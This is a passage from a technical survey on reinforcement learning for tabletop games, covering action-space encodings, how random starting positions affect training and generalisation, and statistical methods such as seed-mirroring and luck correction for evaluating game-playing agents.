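Bamford and Ovalle tested their trees on five versions of a small puzzle about pushing coloured boxes. In the largest version, the agent picks a box by its two coordinates and chooses how to move it. The tree needed 30 outputs for this, while a shallower tree that treated each pair of coordinates as one choice needed 142 and performed about the same. A flat list of actions would have needed 1,560.

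When Bamford and Ovalle merged the separate masks into one that ignored earlier choices, agents did about as badly as with no mask. For example, if there are boxes at (2, 5) and (7, 3), a merged mask allows 2 or 7 for the first coordinate and 5 or 3 for the second, so the agent can pick the empty square (2, 3).

One weakness of the method is that earlier choices affect later ones only through the mask. If two boxes can both move in every direction, the network has to give "left" the same probability for both.

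PyTAG builds action trees but then flattens them, so that every leaf has its own output. The trees help programmers number the actions and build the masks, but they don't make the network smaller. Deep-learning software works fastest on regular arrays, and most of these trees are irregular because some cards need more choices than others. Of the five games in the 2023 paper, only Tic Tac Toe and Stratego have regular trees. Huang and Ontañón's agents get around this irregularity by always choosing all eight parts of an action, and the game ignores the parts it doesn't need.

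### Choosing an action in parts

An agent can also choose each part of an action separately. In Balatro, a player with eight cards can select up to five of them in 218 ways, then play or discard the selection. Vikram P and colleagues let the agent add one card at a time before playing or discarding, which takes ten outputs for the cards and two for playing and discarding. Together with similar changes elsewhere, this reduced about 3,000 actions to 74. They found that this version trained more stably in early runs than one that chose whole actions at once, but give no figures. The finished agent passed the first round more than 99% of the time but on average reached only about the third of the game's eight stages.

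Splitting an action into smaller choices also increases the number of decisions. Playing five cards takes six decisions instead of one, which makes it harder to work out which decisions contributed to a win.

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same trade-off for movement on a hexagonal map by having the agent move a unit one tile at a time. With six directions at each step, there are 7,776 possible five-step routes, but the agent chooses among only a handful of options at a time.

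Huang and Ontañón's agents choose all the parts at the same time, so they make fewer decisions. On their largest map, a flat list of actions would have had about 3 billion entries, most of which differ only in parts that the game ignores. Removing these duplicates would leave about 350,000 actions, which is still far too many to learn one by one. The network had 1,188 outputs.

*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) instead uses a network that produces a whole combination of actions and improves it over several rounds. In tests on Atari games, agents planned several moves at once. A standard value-based agent that treated each sequence as a separate action failed to learn in a reasonable time once sequences were longer than four moves. With 18 joystick actions, there are about 105,000 sequences of four moves and nearly 1.9 million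 of five. The diffusion agents handled sequences of up to 32 moves.

### Scoring actions from their descriptions

A network can do without a fixed list of actions if it takes a description of each legal action as an input. One part of the network turns the observation $o$ into a vector $f(o)$, and another turns the description $x_a$ of an action into a vector $g(x_a)$ of the same length. The logit is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries:

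$$l_a = f(o) \cdot g(x_a)$$

The same weights score every action, so the number of legal actions can change from turn to turn. But the program has to list and score each one, which would be slow in a state with millions of legal actions.

In Balatro's shop, for example, the network produces one vector for the agent's current preferences and compares it with a vector for each item on sale. The agent can therefore learn to favour a particular joker wherever it appears, rather than learning about "the first item in the shop", as it would with a flat list. Actions that involve no item, such as leaving the shop, have separate outputs.

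Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses a fixed list of 1,880 moves. Each square has one learned vector as a starting point and another as a destination, and a move's score comes from the dot product of its two vectors. What the network learns about a good destination can therefore help it judge every move that ends there. With deep search, the program reached a very high rating of about 3,250, but Braun credits the system as a whole rather than any one part.

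Of the three designs, the one in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* is the closest match for a tabletop game with changing options. It scores only the legal plays, each described by 80 numbers that include the cards' ranks and suits. An earlier Big 2 agent used a masked list of 1,695 actions instead. The new agent won 43.5% of its four-player games against the strongest of three simple opponents, where equally skilled players would each win 25%. This result shows that scoring descriptions works, but the study doesn't test whether it works better than a masked list under the same conditions.

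A network can also learn the vectors from training alone. An *embedding* is a short list of numbers that a network learns for each item, ideally so that similar items get similar numbers. Huang and Ontañón mention a 2015 proposal by Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, in which the network outputs a point in the embedding space and the program looks for the legal actions nearest to it. The network doesn't need a separate output for every action, but the method depends on nearby actions having similar effects.

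The difference between a description and a learned embedding matters most when a game gains new cards. The Balatro agent has an embedding for each card's identity, which would be meaningless for a card that never came up in training. A description using familiar features would work immediately, as long as those features cover what the card does. Rank and suit are enough to describe any card in Big 2. In Dominion, much of what matters is in the card's text, which a short list of numbers can't easily capture.

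## Why do random starting positions make learning harder?

Even with a good encoding, a network learning Catan faces a new board in almost every game, because players lay out the island's 19 hexagonal tiles at random before they start. Random boards are one of four sources of variety in tabletop games, each of which affects a learner differently.

| Source of variety | Example | What a player knows at the first decision |
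|---|---|---|
| Visible random board | Catan's tiles and numbers | The whole result |
| Hidden deal | The order of Love Letter's deck | The odds and their own card |
| Chance during play | Catan's dice | The odds |
| Setup chosen by the players | The arrangement of pieces in Stratego | Their own choice |

A policy can adapt to a visible board from its first move, but not to a hidden deal, because two games with the same hand and different decks produce the same observation. For the learner, drawing from a shuffled deck that nobody has looked at is equivalent to drawing a random card each time, so a hidden deal acts much like dice. The two differ once a player learns part of the order, as in Exploding Kittens, where a player who defuses a kitten chooses where in the draw pile to put it back.

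Setups chosen by players don't follow fixed odds. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which is possible in about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ ways, but sensible players use only a tiny fraction of them. Players who improve also change their setups, so the mix of starting states can drift during self-play. (In the PyTAG experiments, Balla and colleagues describe the Stratego actions purely as moves of pieces, so their agents probably didn't choose their own setups.)

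Catan has all four sources of variation. In *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network*, Gendre and Kaneko (2020) trained agents on a two-player version with a randomly arranged island, a face-down pile of development cards, dice, and two starting settlements for each player to place.

### How many boards does Catan have?

The tiles are one desert, four each of forest, pasture and fields, and three each of hills and mountains. Swapping two forests leaves the board unchanged, so the number of terrain layouts is

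$$\frac{19!}{4!\,4!\,4!\,3!\,3!} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{11}$$

Every tile except the desert also gets a number, which decides the dice rolls that make it produce resources. Of the 18 number tokens, 2 and 12 appear once and eight other numbers appear twice, which gives

$$\frac{18!}{2^8} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{13}$$

Multiplying the two gives about $6 \times 10^{24}$ boards. Counting rotations and reflections as the same board divides this by about 12, and placement rules reduce it further. A common rule keeps the 6s and 8s apart, and one standard setup lays the numbers in a fixed order along a spiral. Even if every number were fixed, more than 200 billion terrain layouts would remain.

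The PyTAG agents trained for one million steps, where each step was a single decision. Even if a Catan agent trained for as many steps and began a new game at every step, it would see only one in every $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible boards.

Gendre and Kaneko's agent trained for far longer, on about 1.9 billion moves over five weeks. Its training still covered at most one in every $3 \times 10^{15}$ possible boards, yet it won 56.5% of its games against a well-known hand-written Catan program, presumably playing almost all of those games on boards it had not trained on. The number of possible boards is therefore a poor guide to how hard the game is to learn. An agent that judges a building site by the resources around it and how likely their numbers are to be rolled can use the same judgement on nearly any board.

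### What does variety do to the training signal?

An agent that kept meeting the same position could try each move many times and compare the average results. When positions seldom recur, it has to pool results from different positions, and those results differ for reasons unrelated to the move.

Suppose half of all Catan boards favour the agent's seat, so that it wins 80% of games on them, and it wins 20% on the rest. Let $W$ be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let $c$ be the kind of board. The variance of $W$ has two parts:

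$$\text{Var}(W) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}(W \mid c)\right] + \text{Var}_c\left(\mathbb{E}[W \mid c]\right)$$

Here, the total of 0.25 is made up of 0.16 from the uncertainty that remains on a known board and 0.09 from the difference between boards.

Suppose one opening wins five percentage points more often than another. An agent that ignores the board needs about 800 games with each opening before that difference is twice its standard error. PPO's critic can reduce this to about 510 games if it has learned to tell the two kinds of board apart, because subtracting the result it predicts for each kind removes the 0.09 of variance between them. But if the difference lies in a hidden deal that isn't part of the critic's input, the 0.09 remains.

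The noise then enters the update. At the start of each update, PPO's objective has the gradient

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions in the batch. Averaging over more decisions reduces noise, but decisions from the same game share a starting state, so they don't count as independent evidence about it. In 2023, Balla and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel, which means that only a few starts were in play at any moment. If most of them happened to be lucky, the update would make the moves in those games more likely, good and bad alike. PPO's clipping limits the size of such a mistake but doesn't correct its direction.

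Random starts also make credit assignment harder. After a win, the agent has to work out how much of the result was due to its own decisions, the dice and its starting position. Goodman and colleagues found that in Catan, the board layout has more effect on who wins than the dice do.

There is little direct evidence for this chain of effects. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues tried Rainbow, a value-based method, and at first it learned almost nothing. They suspected that the diversity of the levels made the gradients noisy, so they ran eight workers in parallel and averaged their gradients. Rainbow then did much better. They didn't report measuring the noise, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

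### How does variety prevent memorising?

If a game always starts the same way and has no other randomness, an agent can succeed by learning a fixed list of moves. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated this by giving agents the same sequence of Procgen levels in every episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in a random order instead, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

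When games begin from many different starting positions, a memorised response is rarely rewarded because its position rarely comes up, and updates from the other positions move the shared weights in other directions. A rule that works from most positions is reinforced in nearly every game. Training on a distribution of levels therefore favours general rules. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system that generates machine-learning tasks, gives the same explanation for the approach's success.

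A little variety isn't enough, because networks can memorise a lot. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how much variety agents need in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Each seed produces one level. Agents trained for 256 million steps, either on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels or on a new level every time. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

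| Training levels | Training score | Score on new levels | Gap | Gap with a simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on both the network and the game. In one set of randomly generated mazes, the agent saw only the area around it and needed memory. The gap there was still nearly 12 points at 16,000 levels and fell below one point only at 64,000. Card games also hide part of the state, so they may need many levels too. In Procgen, closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels.

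More variety didn't always make training harder. In a larger version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 on 100 levels to 10.4 on 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues think a large set works as a natural curriculum, because the agent can learn skills on its easy levels and use them on hard ones. A random deal in a card game could help in the same way if some deals are much easier to play than others.

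### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this method. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) use Procgen with 200 training levels. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on only 20 levels and tests them on 500 new ones.

In the largest recent experiment of this kind, *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated Super Mario Bros. levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing levels, and two of the three kinds also earned rewards for collecting items or killing enemies.

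| Training levels | Runner: new levels won | Collector: new levels won | Killer: new levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 85.5% | 68.0% |

These percentages overstate how reliably the agents win, because a level counts as won if the agent finishes it in any of ten attempts. The killer's drop at 50,000 levels may be due to limited training. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so with more levels it spent less time on each. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies takes more practice than running, but they didn't test this by training for longer.

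The experiment closest to a tabletop game uses competitive Pokémon, where two players each bring a team of six creatures and pick four for the battle. Both players act at once, and moves have partly random effects. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VGC-Bench* that about $10^{139}$ teams are possible. They trained agents with sets of 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, then had each pair of agents play 100 games.

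With the one team all the agents had practised, the 1-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92 to 8. With four teams new to both, the 30-team agent won 67 to 33. Training on more teams made the agent much worse with the familiar team but better with new ones, as the theory predicts. But the benefit didn't grow steadily with the number of teams. On the new teams, the 10-team agent beat the 30-team agent 55 to 45, a difference small enough to be chance.

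Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Angliss and colleagues entered the highest-rated agent for each number of teams, and these agents differed in training scheme as well as in number of teams. The agents had also started by imitating human games, which may have included the "new" teams or similar ones.

### What has helped?

Larger networks helped in both CoinRun and Procgen, where the smallest network almost completely failed to learn. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also used 500 CoinRun levels to test several standard ways to discourage memorising: penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network, normalising the signals between layers and covering random patches of the screen. Each improved scores on new levels, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using one.

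Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more, whether by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one or by rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable. These agents learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps. The researchers expected a smaller benefit in games that are already highly random, which would include most of TAG. The kind of randomness also matters. In a 2018 maze study by Zhang and colleagues, which the researchers cite, adding random starts often failed to stop agents from memorising the training mazes.

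A curriculum controls which starting positions the agent sees and when, for example by moving to harder ones as it improves. Arimura and colleagues used a simple, related method, favouring levels the agent had visited less, but they didn't compare it with choosing levels evenly, so it is unclear whether it helped. In 2023, Balla and colleagues proposed a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents for PyTAG. This would leave the starting positions as random as before.

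Reusing a fixed set of seeds makes training easier, but it can make agents perform worse on new starts. In CoinRun, agents with the simpler network that trained on only 100 levels completed 99.5% of those levels but 66.8% of new ones. When every training level was new, they completed 90.9% in training and 90.0% in testing on new levels. As a compromise, an agent could play each new start several times, compare the results and then discard that start. In the Catan example, comparing games from the same start would remove most of the 0.09 of variance due to the start, even if the starts differed in a hidden deal. However, the agent would see fewer starts for the same number of games.

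### Is PyTAG a test of generalisation?

PyTAG's published tests have no held-out starting states, but this matters less for a game with a large deck. When every game begins with a new shuffle, an agent can't memorise a small set of deals, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues accept training scores under those conditions as a reasonable stand-in for scores on new levels. So PyTAG's win rates in Love Letter probably describe play on unfamiliar deals.

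They can't show why an agent does badly. The 2024 agents won only 22% of two-player Love Letter games against one-step look-ahead (OSLA). Perhaps the agents could have mastered a few deals but couldn't find rules that work for all of them, which would be a failure to generalise. Or perhaps they would have lost even if the same ten deals had been repeated throughout training, because they had no memory of earlier turns.

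An experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Choose one game and one opponent, and draw sets of $K$ seeds, with $K$ equal to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.
2. Train a separate agent on each set, and one more on a new seed every game. Repeat this with different sets of the same size.
3. Without further training, test each agent on its own seeds and on several thousand that no agent has used, with the players swapping seats.
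4. Compare the two win rates at each value of $K$.

If agents trained on ten deals win on those deals but lose on new ones, and the gap closes as $K$ grows, the game does test generalisation, and the results show how much variety agents need in training. If agents trained on ten deals lose even on those, something other than the variety of deals makes the game hard. If agents play well and the gap is near zero at every $K$, the starting position hardly matters, perhaps because later chance events supply enough variety.

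In Catan, the seed should fix the board but not the dice, or agents could memorise the rolls. A two-player game of Love Letter needs at least seven rounds, each with its own deal, so the seed should fix the whole series of deals. The drop in the Mario results is a reason to run the larger sets with a longer budget as well. The test also needs many games. Balla and colleagues' 2024 evaluations each used five games per opponent. For an agent that wins half its games, the standard error of the win rate is 22 percentage points over five games and 0.7 over 5,000.

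Even a good result would show only interpolation, because the training and test seeds produce deals from the same deck with the same odds. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a result can reveal little about what an agent has learned. They trained agents to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. The agents then had to choose between two objects, often neither of them identical to the original. They tended to choose objects that shared features with their old goal, and shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. The agents had been able to succeed in thousands of training mazes without learning which feature mattered, because the goal's shape and colour always appeared together.

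Testing an agent under shifted conditions requires changing something that stayed constant during training. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes an agent that trained on box-pushing puzzles with exactly four boxes and then solved 73% to 94% of puzzles with one to nine boxes. This is encouraging, but the puzzles with more boxes may not have been harder, because the puzzle generator's solutions averaged 22 moves with four boxes and 17 with nine.

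Changing one thing at a time also matters because, according to Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) in *KAGE-Bench*, a gap between training and test performance in Procgen usually mixes the effects of changes in appearance and layout. Their benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions for a simple platform game, and each pair differs in one visual respect. New backgrounds or lighting often ruined the agent's play, while changing its character's appearance did little harm.

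Catan would allow the same kind of test. Researchers could train agents only on boards with the desert on the coast, then test them with the desert in the centre. They could also give ore tiles rarely rolled numbers in training and frequently rolled ones in the test, so that an agent that had learned to avoid ore would have to reassess the tiles.

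## How much of a result comes from the starting position and how much from skill?

An agent may win a game of Catan through good play or because it started next to the best tiles. To measure how much this kind of luck affects results, Goodman and colleagues replayed the same random events many times in 15 of TAG's games. They presented the method in a 2024 conference paper, *Measuring Randomness in Tabletop Games*, and in 2025 added players of different strengths and an analysis of experimental error.

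### Replaying one seed a thousand times

MCTS agents of equal strength played each game, with 50 milliseconds for each decision. The researchers drew 200 seeds per game (some of the paper's captions give 100) and ran 1,000 games on each. For a given seed, the shuffles and dice followed the same sequence every time, while the agents' own random numbers changed. The agents had no access to the seed, so they couldn't plan around the cards to come. The researchers recorded how often the first player won with each seed, counting a draw as half a win.

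If chance events made no difference, the 200 win rates would differ only through sampling error. Three measures show how far they depart from that:

- The *span* is the highest win rate minus the lowest.
- The *trimmed span* is the same difference after discarding the most extreme 5% of seeds.
- *Outliers* are seeds whose win rate falls outside the range that would contain 99% of them if the seed had no effect.

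| Game | Players | Span | Trimmed span | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant | 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Dots and Boxes | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Connect 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Puerto Rico | 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 5% |
| Dominion | 2 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Seven Wonders | 3 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 72% |
| Can't Stop | 2 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Colt Express | 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Catan | 3 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 81% |
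| Hearts | 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 81% |
| Stratego | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 94% |
| Sushi Go! | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 76% |
| Virus! | 2 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Love Letter | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 88% |
| Poker | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 95% |

A trimmed span of 0.06 indicates no effect. Over 1,000 games between equal players, a win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error alone spreads the middle 95% of win rates over about 6 points. Dots and Boxes, which has no chance events, has a span of exactly 0.06. In Dominion, the first player's chances of winning differ by 27 points between a very good seed and a very bad one. In Poker, they range from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory.

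The Poker result depends a lot on TAG's version of the game, in which each player starts with 50 chips and the big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) is 10. A game therefore lasts a few hands, or just one if the players bet everything. Stratego has no dice or cards, so its figures are presumably high because TAG arranges the pieces at random.

These measures show how unequal the seats are, not how much an agent has to adapt. If two players each drew a card and the higher card won, the trimmed span would be 1, but an agent would have nothing to learn. Diamant turns over random cards throughout the game but has a trimmed span of only 0.05, probably because each card affects everyone in the cave in the same way. A large seed effect is therefore not evidence that a game is a good test of generalisation.

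### Map, dice and characters

A seed fixes both the starting position and the later dice rolls and shuffles. To separate these effects, Goodman and colleagues used separate seeds for some sources of chance, then fixed one source at a time and let everything else vary.

| Game | Trimmed span with everything fixed | Trimmed span with one source fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Catan | 0.51 | Map 0.31; dice 0.11 |
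| Colt Express | 0.50 | Characters 0.38; round cards 0.11; train layout 0.08 |
| Seven Wonders | 0.34 | Player boards 0.21; card decks 0.18 |
| Dominion | 0.27 | First shuffle 0.18 |

In Colt Express, each player's character has a special ability, and the deal of characters affects the result far more than the layout of the train, whose effect is barely larger than sampling error. The designer has said that making the characters distinctive was more important than balancing them. In Dominion, the first shuffle decides how a player's seven Copper cards are divided between the first two hands. Five times in six the split is three and four, and otherwise it is two and five. The five to ten later reshuffles appear to matter less than the first shuffle.

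The method probably understates the importance of later events, though. In Catan, a run of sixes helps whoever has built next to a 6, and who that is depends on the map. When the researchers fix the dice and vary the map, the same rolls help the first player in some games and hurt them in others, so most of the rolls' effect averages out.

If the win rates follow a bell curve, the trimmed span covers 3.92 standard deviations. After subtracting sampling error, this gives a rough variance for the Catan win rates of 0.017 with everything fixed, 0.006 with only the map fixed and 0.001 with only the dice fixed. The remaining 0.010 or so, more than half the total, comes mainly from the combination of map and dice. Goodman and colleagues suggest this interaction as one reason why the map's effect is so much smaller than the total. The map has a larger effect than the dice when each acts alone, but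 the dice also matter through their interaction with the map.

In Dominion, too, the players have bought different cards in each of the 1,000 games by the third or fourth reshuffle, so the same random numbers no longer deal the same hands. A fixed seed therefore gives one player a consistent advantage mainly through events before the games diverge.

### Stronger players, larger effects

Goodman and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that had 2, 10, 50 or 250 milliseconds per decision, and with agents that moved at random. In most games, the seed mattered more as the players grew stronger, because random players usually waste the good hands that strong players turn into wins. In poker, the seed had a large effect even between random players, who have only a few options and so fewer ways to waste good cards. In Virus!, the effect jumped once the agents had 2 milliseconds per decision,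 then levelled off. Hearts showed little trend, and the researchers don't know why.

Weak play can entirely hide the effect of the starting position. In the 2024 experiments, the seed made no difference in Catan, although players have long complained about unfair boards. The researchers suspected that their agents were the cause, because MCTS with 50 milliseconds and no knowledge of the game plays Catan very badly. For the 2025 paper, they trained a function to evaluate Catan positions, using games between progressively stronger agents, and the trimmed span was 0.51. With the new agents, the first player won only 22% of games, compared with an equal share of 33%, so better agents might change the span again.

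If an experiment with trained agents finds that the starting position hardly matters, this may be because the agents aren't good enough to exploit it. As they improve, the starting position is likely to explain more of each result.

Results on individual seeds can differ from the average pattern. On 17% of Dominion seeds and 16% of Poker and Virus! seeds, the first player's win rate at a middle level of strength was clearly above or below the rates at both neighbouring levels. Chance alone would produce about 2%. Goodman and colleagues suggest that in Poker, a weaker agent may bet too boldly on a medium hand and benefit because the opponent happens to hold something worse on that seed. A test on a handful of seeds could therefore rank a worse policy above a better one, however many times it repeated each seed.

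### Playing each seed twice

Random starts might seem to make a win rate less certain than the usual formulas suggest, because luck enters twice, first in the seed and then in the play. For wins and losses, it doesn't. Let $X$ be 1 if the first player wins and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the probability of winning on a given seed, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p$ over all seeds. Since $X$ is only ever 0 or 1, $X^2 = X$, and so

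$$\text{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2 = \bar{p} - \bar{p}^2 = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

The variance of a win-or-loss result depends only on the average win rate, so the standard error for a proportion is correct as long as every game uses a new seed. This wouldn't hold for points scored, where differences between seeds add variance.

An experimenter can do better by playing each seed twice and swapping the seats. Suppose agents A and B are equally strong and there are no draws. A wins the first game with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so on every seed A can expect exactly one win from the pair. The seed no longer adds any variance between pairs, and only the variance within each game remains. If $Y$ is the number of games A wins,

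$$\text{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p) + (1-p)p\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

Dividing by two gives the variance per game, which can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right] = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \text{Var}(p)$$

Mirroring therefore removes exactly the part of the variance due to the seed. In the example of good and bad Catan boards, that part was 0.09 out of 0.25. If no seed favours any player, mirroring does not reduce the variance.

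Goodman and colleagues calculated the gain for 1,000 games, played either on 1,000 seeds or as mirrored pairs on 500 seeds. The table gives some of their figures, with the full width of the 95% interval in percentage points. The seed's share is the fraction of the variance that mirroring removes.

| Game | Variance, single games | Variance, mirrored | Seed's share | Interval, single games | Interval, mirrored |
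|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Dominion | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Colt Express | 0.248 | 0.220 | 11% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Love Letter | 0.250 | 0.218 | 13% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Sushi Go! | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Poker | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% | 6.2 | 3.5 |

The last figure, 3.5 points, is probably a mistake, because a variance of 0.113 over 1,000 games gives an interval 4.2 points wide. Poker still gains far more than any other game, but its interval shrinks by about a third rather than nearly half.

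Love Letter has a trimmed span of 0.87, but the seed accounts for only 13% of the variance in who wins a single game, because on most seeds either player can still win. In Dominion, the seed accounts for about 2% of that variance.

Goodman and colleagues write that the benefit of mirroring can't be formally quantified in an ordinary experiment, because nobody knows in advance how $p$ varies between seeds. An experimenter can still calculate error bars without knowing this, by treating each pair as one observation and calculating the standard error from how much the pairs' scores vary. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of language models playing mahjong, extends this to four players by having an agent play each of 25 seeds from all four seats. In its longer runs, the study groups the four games on each seed when calculating standard errors.

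Mirroring is now common in tests of language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-game test run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle that can swap the players on the same seed whenever the seat might matter. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier poker test on the same platform, in which each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards. It notes that the two versions of a deal diverge as the models make different choices, so mirroring reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it.

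Goodman and colleagues also suggest selecting seeds on which equal players win equally often. If one side always wins on a seed, mirrored games give each player one win regardless of skill, so dropping such seeds should reveal differences in skill in fewer games. However, the win rate would then describe the selected seeds rather than the game as people play it.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose an agent wins 50 games out of 100. The standard error is

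$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points, either side. The agent's true win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games. With fewer games, a result may say almost nothing. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests language models on ten board games, with 12 appearances per model in each. One model's score of 66.7% at Splendor has a 95% interval from 40.0% to 90.9%.

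It takes many more games to show that an agent with a true win rate of 55% is better than even. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, covers this kind of problem. The usual formula is

$$N = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p_1$ is 0.55. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 limits the risk of declaring an even player different to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The test then requires about 780 games, or about 1,050 for a 90% chance.

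If mirroring reduced the variance as much as it does between equal players, it would cut the 780 games to about 640 in Sushi Go! and 355 in Poker. In Dominion, it would cut fewer than 20 games.

Comparing two agents through their results against a third takes more games, because both win rates are uncertain. Each agent needs about 1,560 games to distinguish a 55% win rate from a 50% one with the same error rates. Having both agents play the same seeds from every seat reduces this number.

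### Subtracting the luck

Poker researchers have another method, which estimates how lucky each player was and corrects the result. It needs a function $V$ that estimates how good a position is for the player. In its simplest form, the corrected result is

$$\hat{Y} = Y - \sum_k \left(V(s_k) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s'_k)\right]\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the state after the $k$-th chance event and $s'_k$ stands for the states that might have followed instead. If a dice roll raises a Catan player's estimated chance of winning from an average of 0.50 to 0.56, the formula takes 0.06 off that player's result. Good and bad luck cancel on average, so the correction introduces no bias even when $V$ is inaccurate. A more accurate $V$ removes more of the noise.

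*AIVAT* (2016) extends this to the random choices of players whose policies are known. In its poker tests, the standard deviation fell by about two-thirds, so an experimenter needed a tenth as many hands.

The freedom to choose $V$ can also produce absurd results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted $V$ to the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating, from a match between a poker program and professionals. All 14 players then appeared to be winning more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Experimenters therefore have to fix $V$ before they see the test games. Kim and Sandholm also cut the number of hands needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to results for which $V$ was uncertain, though this can introduce some bias.

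TAG could support such corrections, because its forward model can generate the rolls and cards that might have come up. A PPO agent's critic might serve as $V$ if training finished before the evaluation began.

### Does the deal matter in poker?

Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, concluded that chance has very little influence on the result of a poker hand. They studied about 150,000 two-player hands against DeepStack, a strong poker program, including 45,000 by professionals. Their measure is the share of the variance in a player's profit that the cards explain on average:

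$$\frac{\text{Var}_c\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c]\right)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $c$ is the full set of cards and $Y$ the profit from the hand. The result was typically between 0% and 2%. With a win or loss as $Y$ and the seed as $c$, this is the same quantity as the seed's share above, which is 55% for TAG's Poker.

The two studies applied it to different outcomes. One used the profit from each hand, which can be almost any number of chips and depends heavily on how far the players raise the bets. The same cards might lead to an early fold in one game and an enormous pot in another. For the professional with the most hands in the data, profit per hand had a standard deviation of about 18 big blinds, while the expected profit varied from deal to deal by only about 1.6. Goodman and colleagues recorded only who won the whole game, so the size of the pots mattered only by affecting who ran out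 of chips.

The stacks were also much larger in *DeepStack* (2017), which reports that each player began a hand with 200 big blinds, compared with five in TAG. With five, players soon bet everything, and the result then depends on the cards. With 200, they have several rounds of betting in which to bluff, fold or limit a loss.

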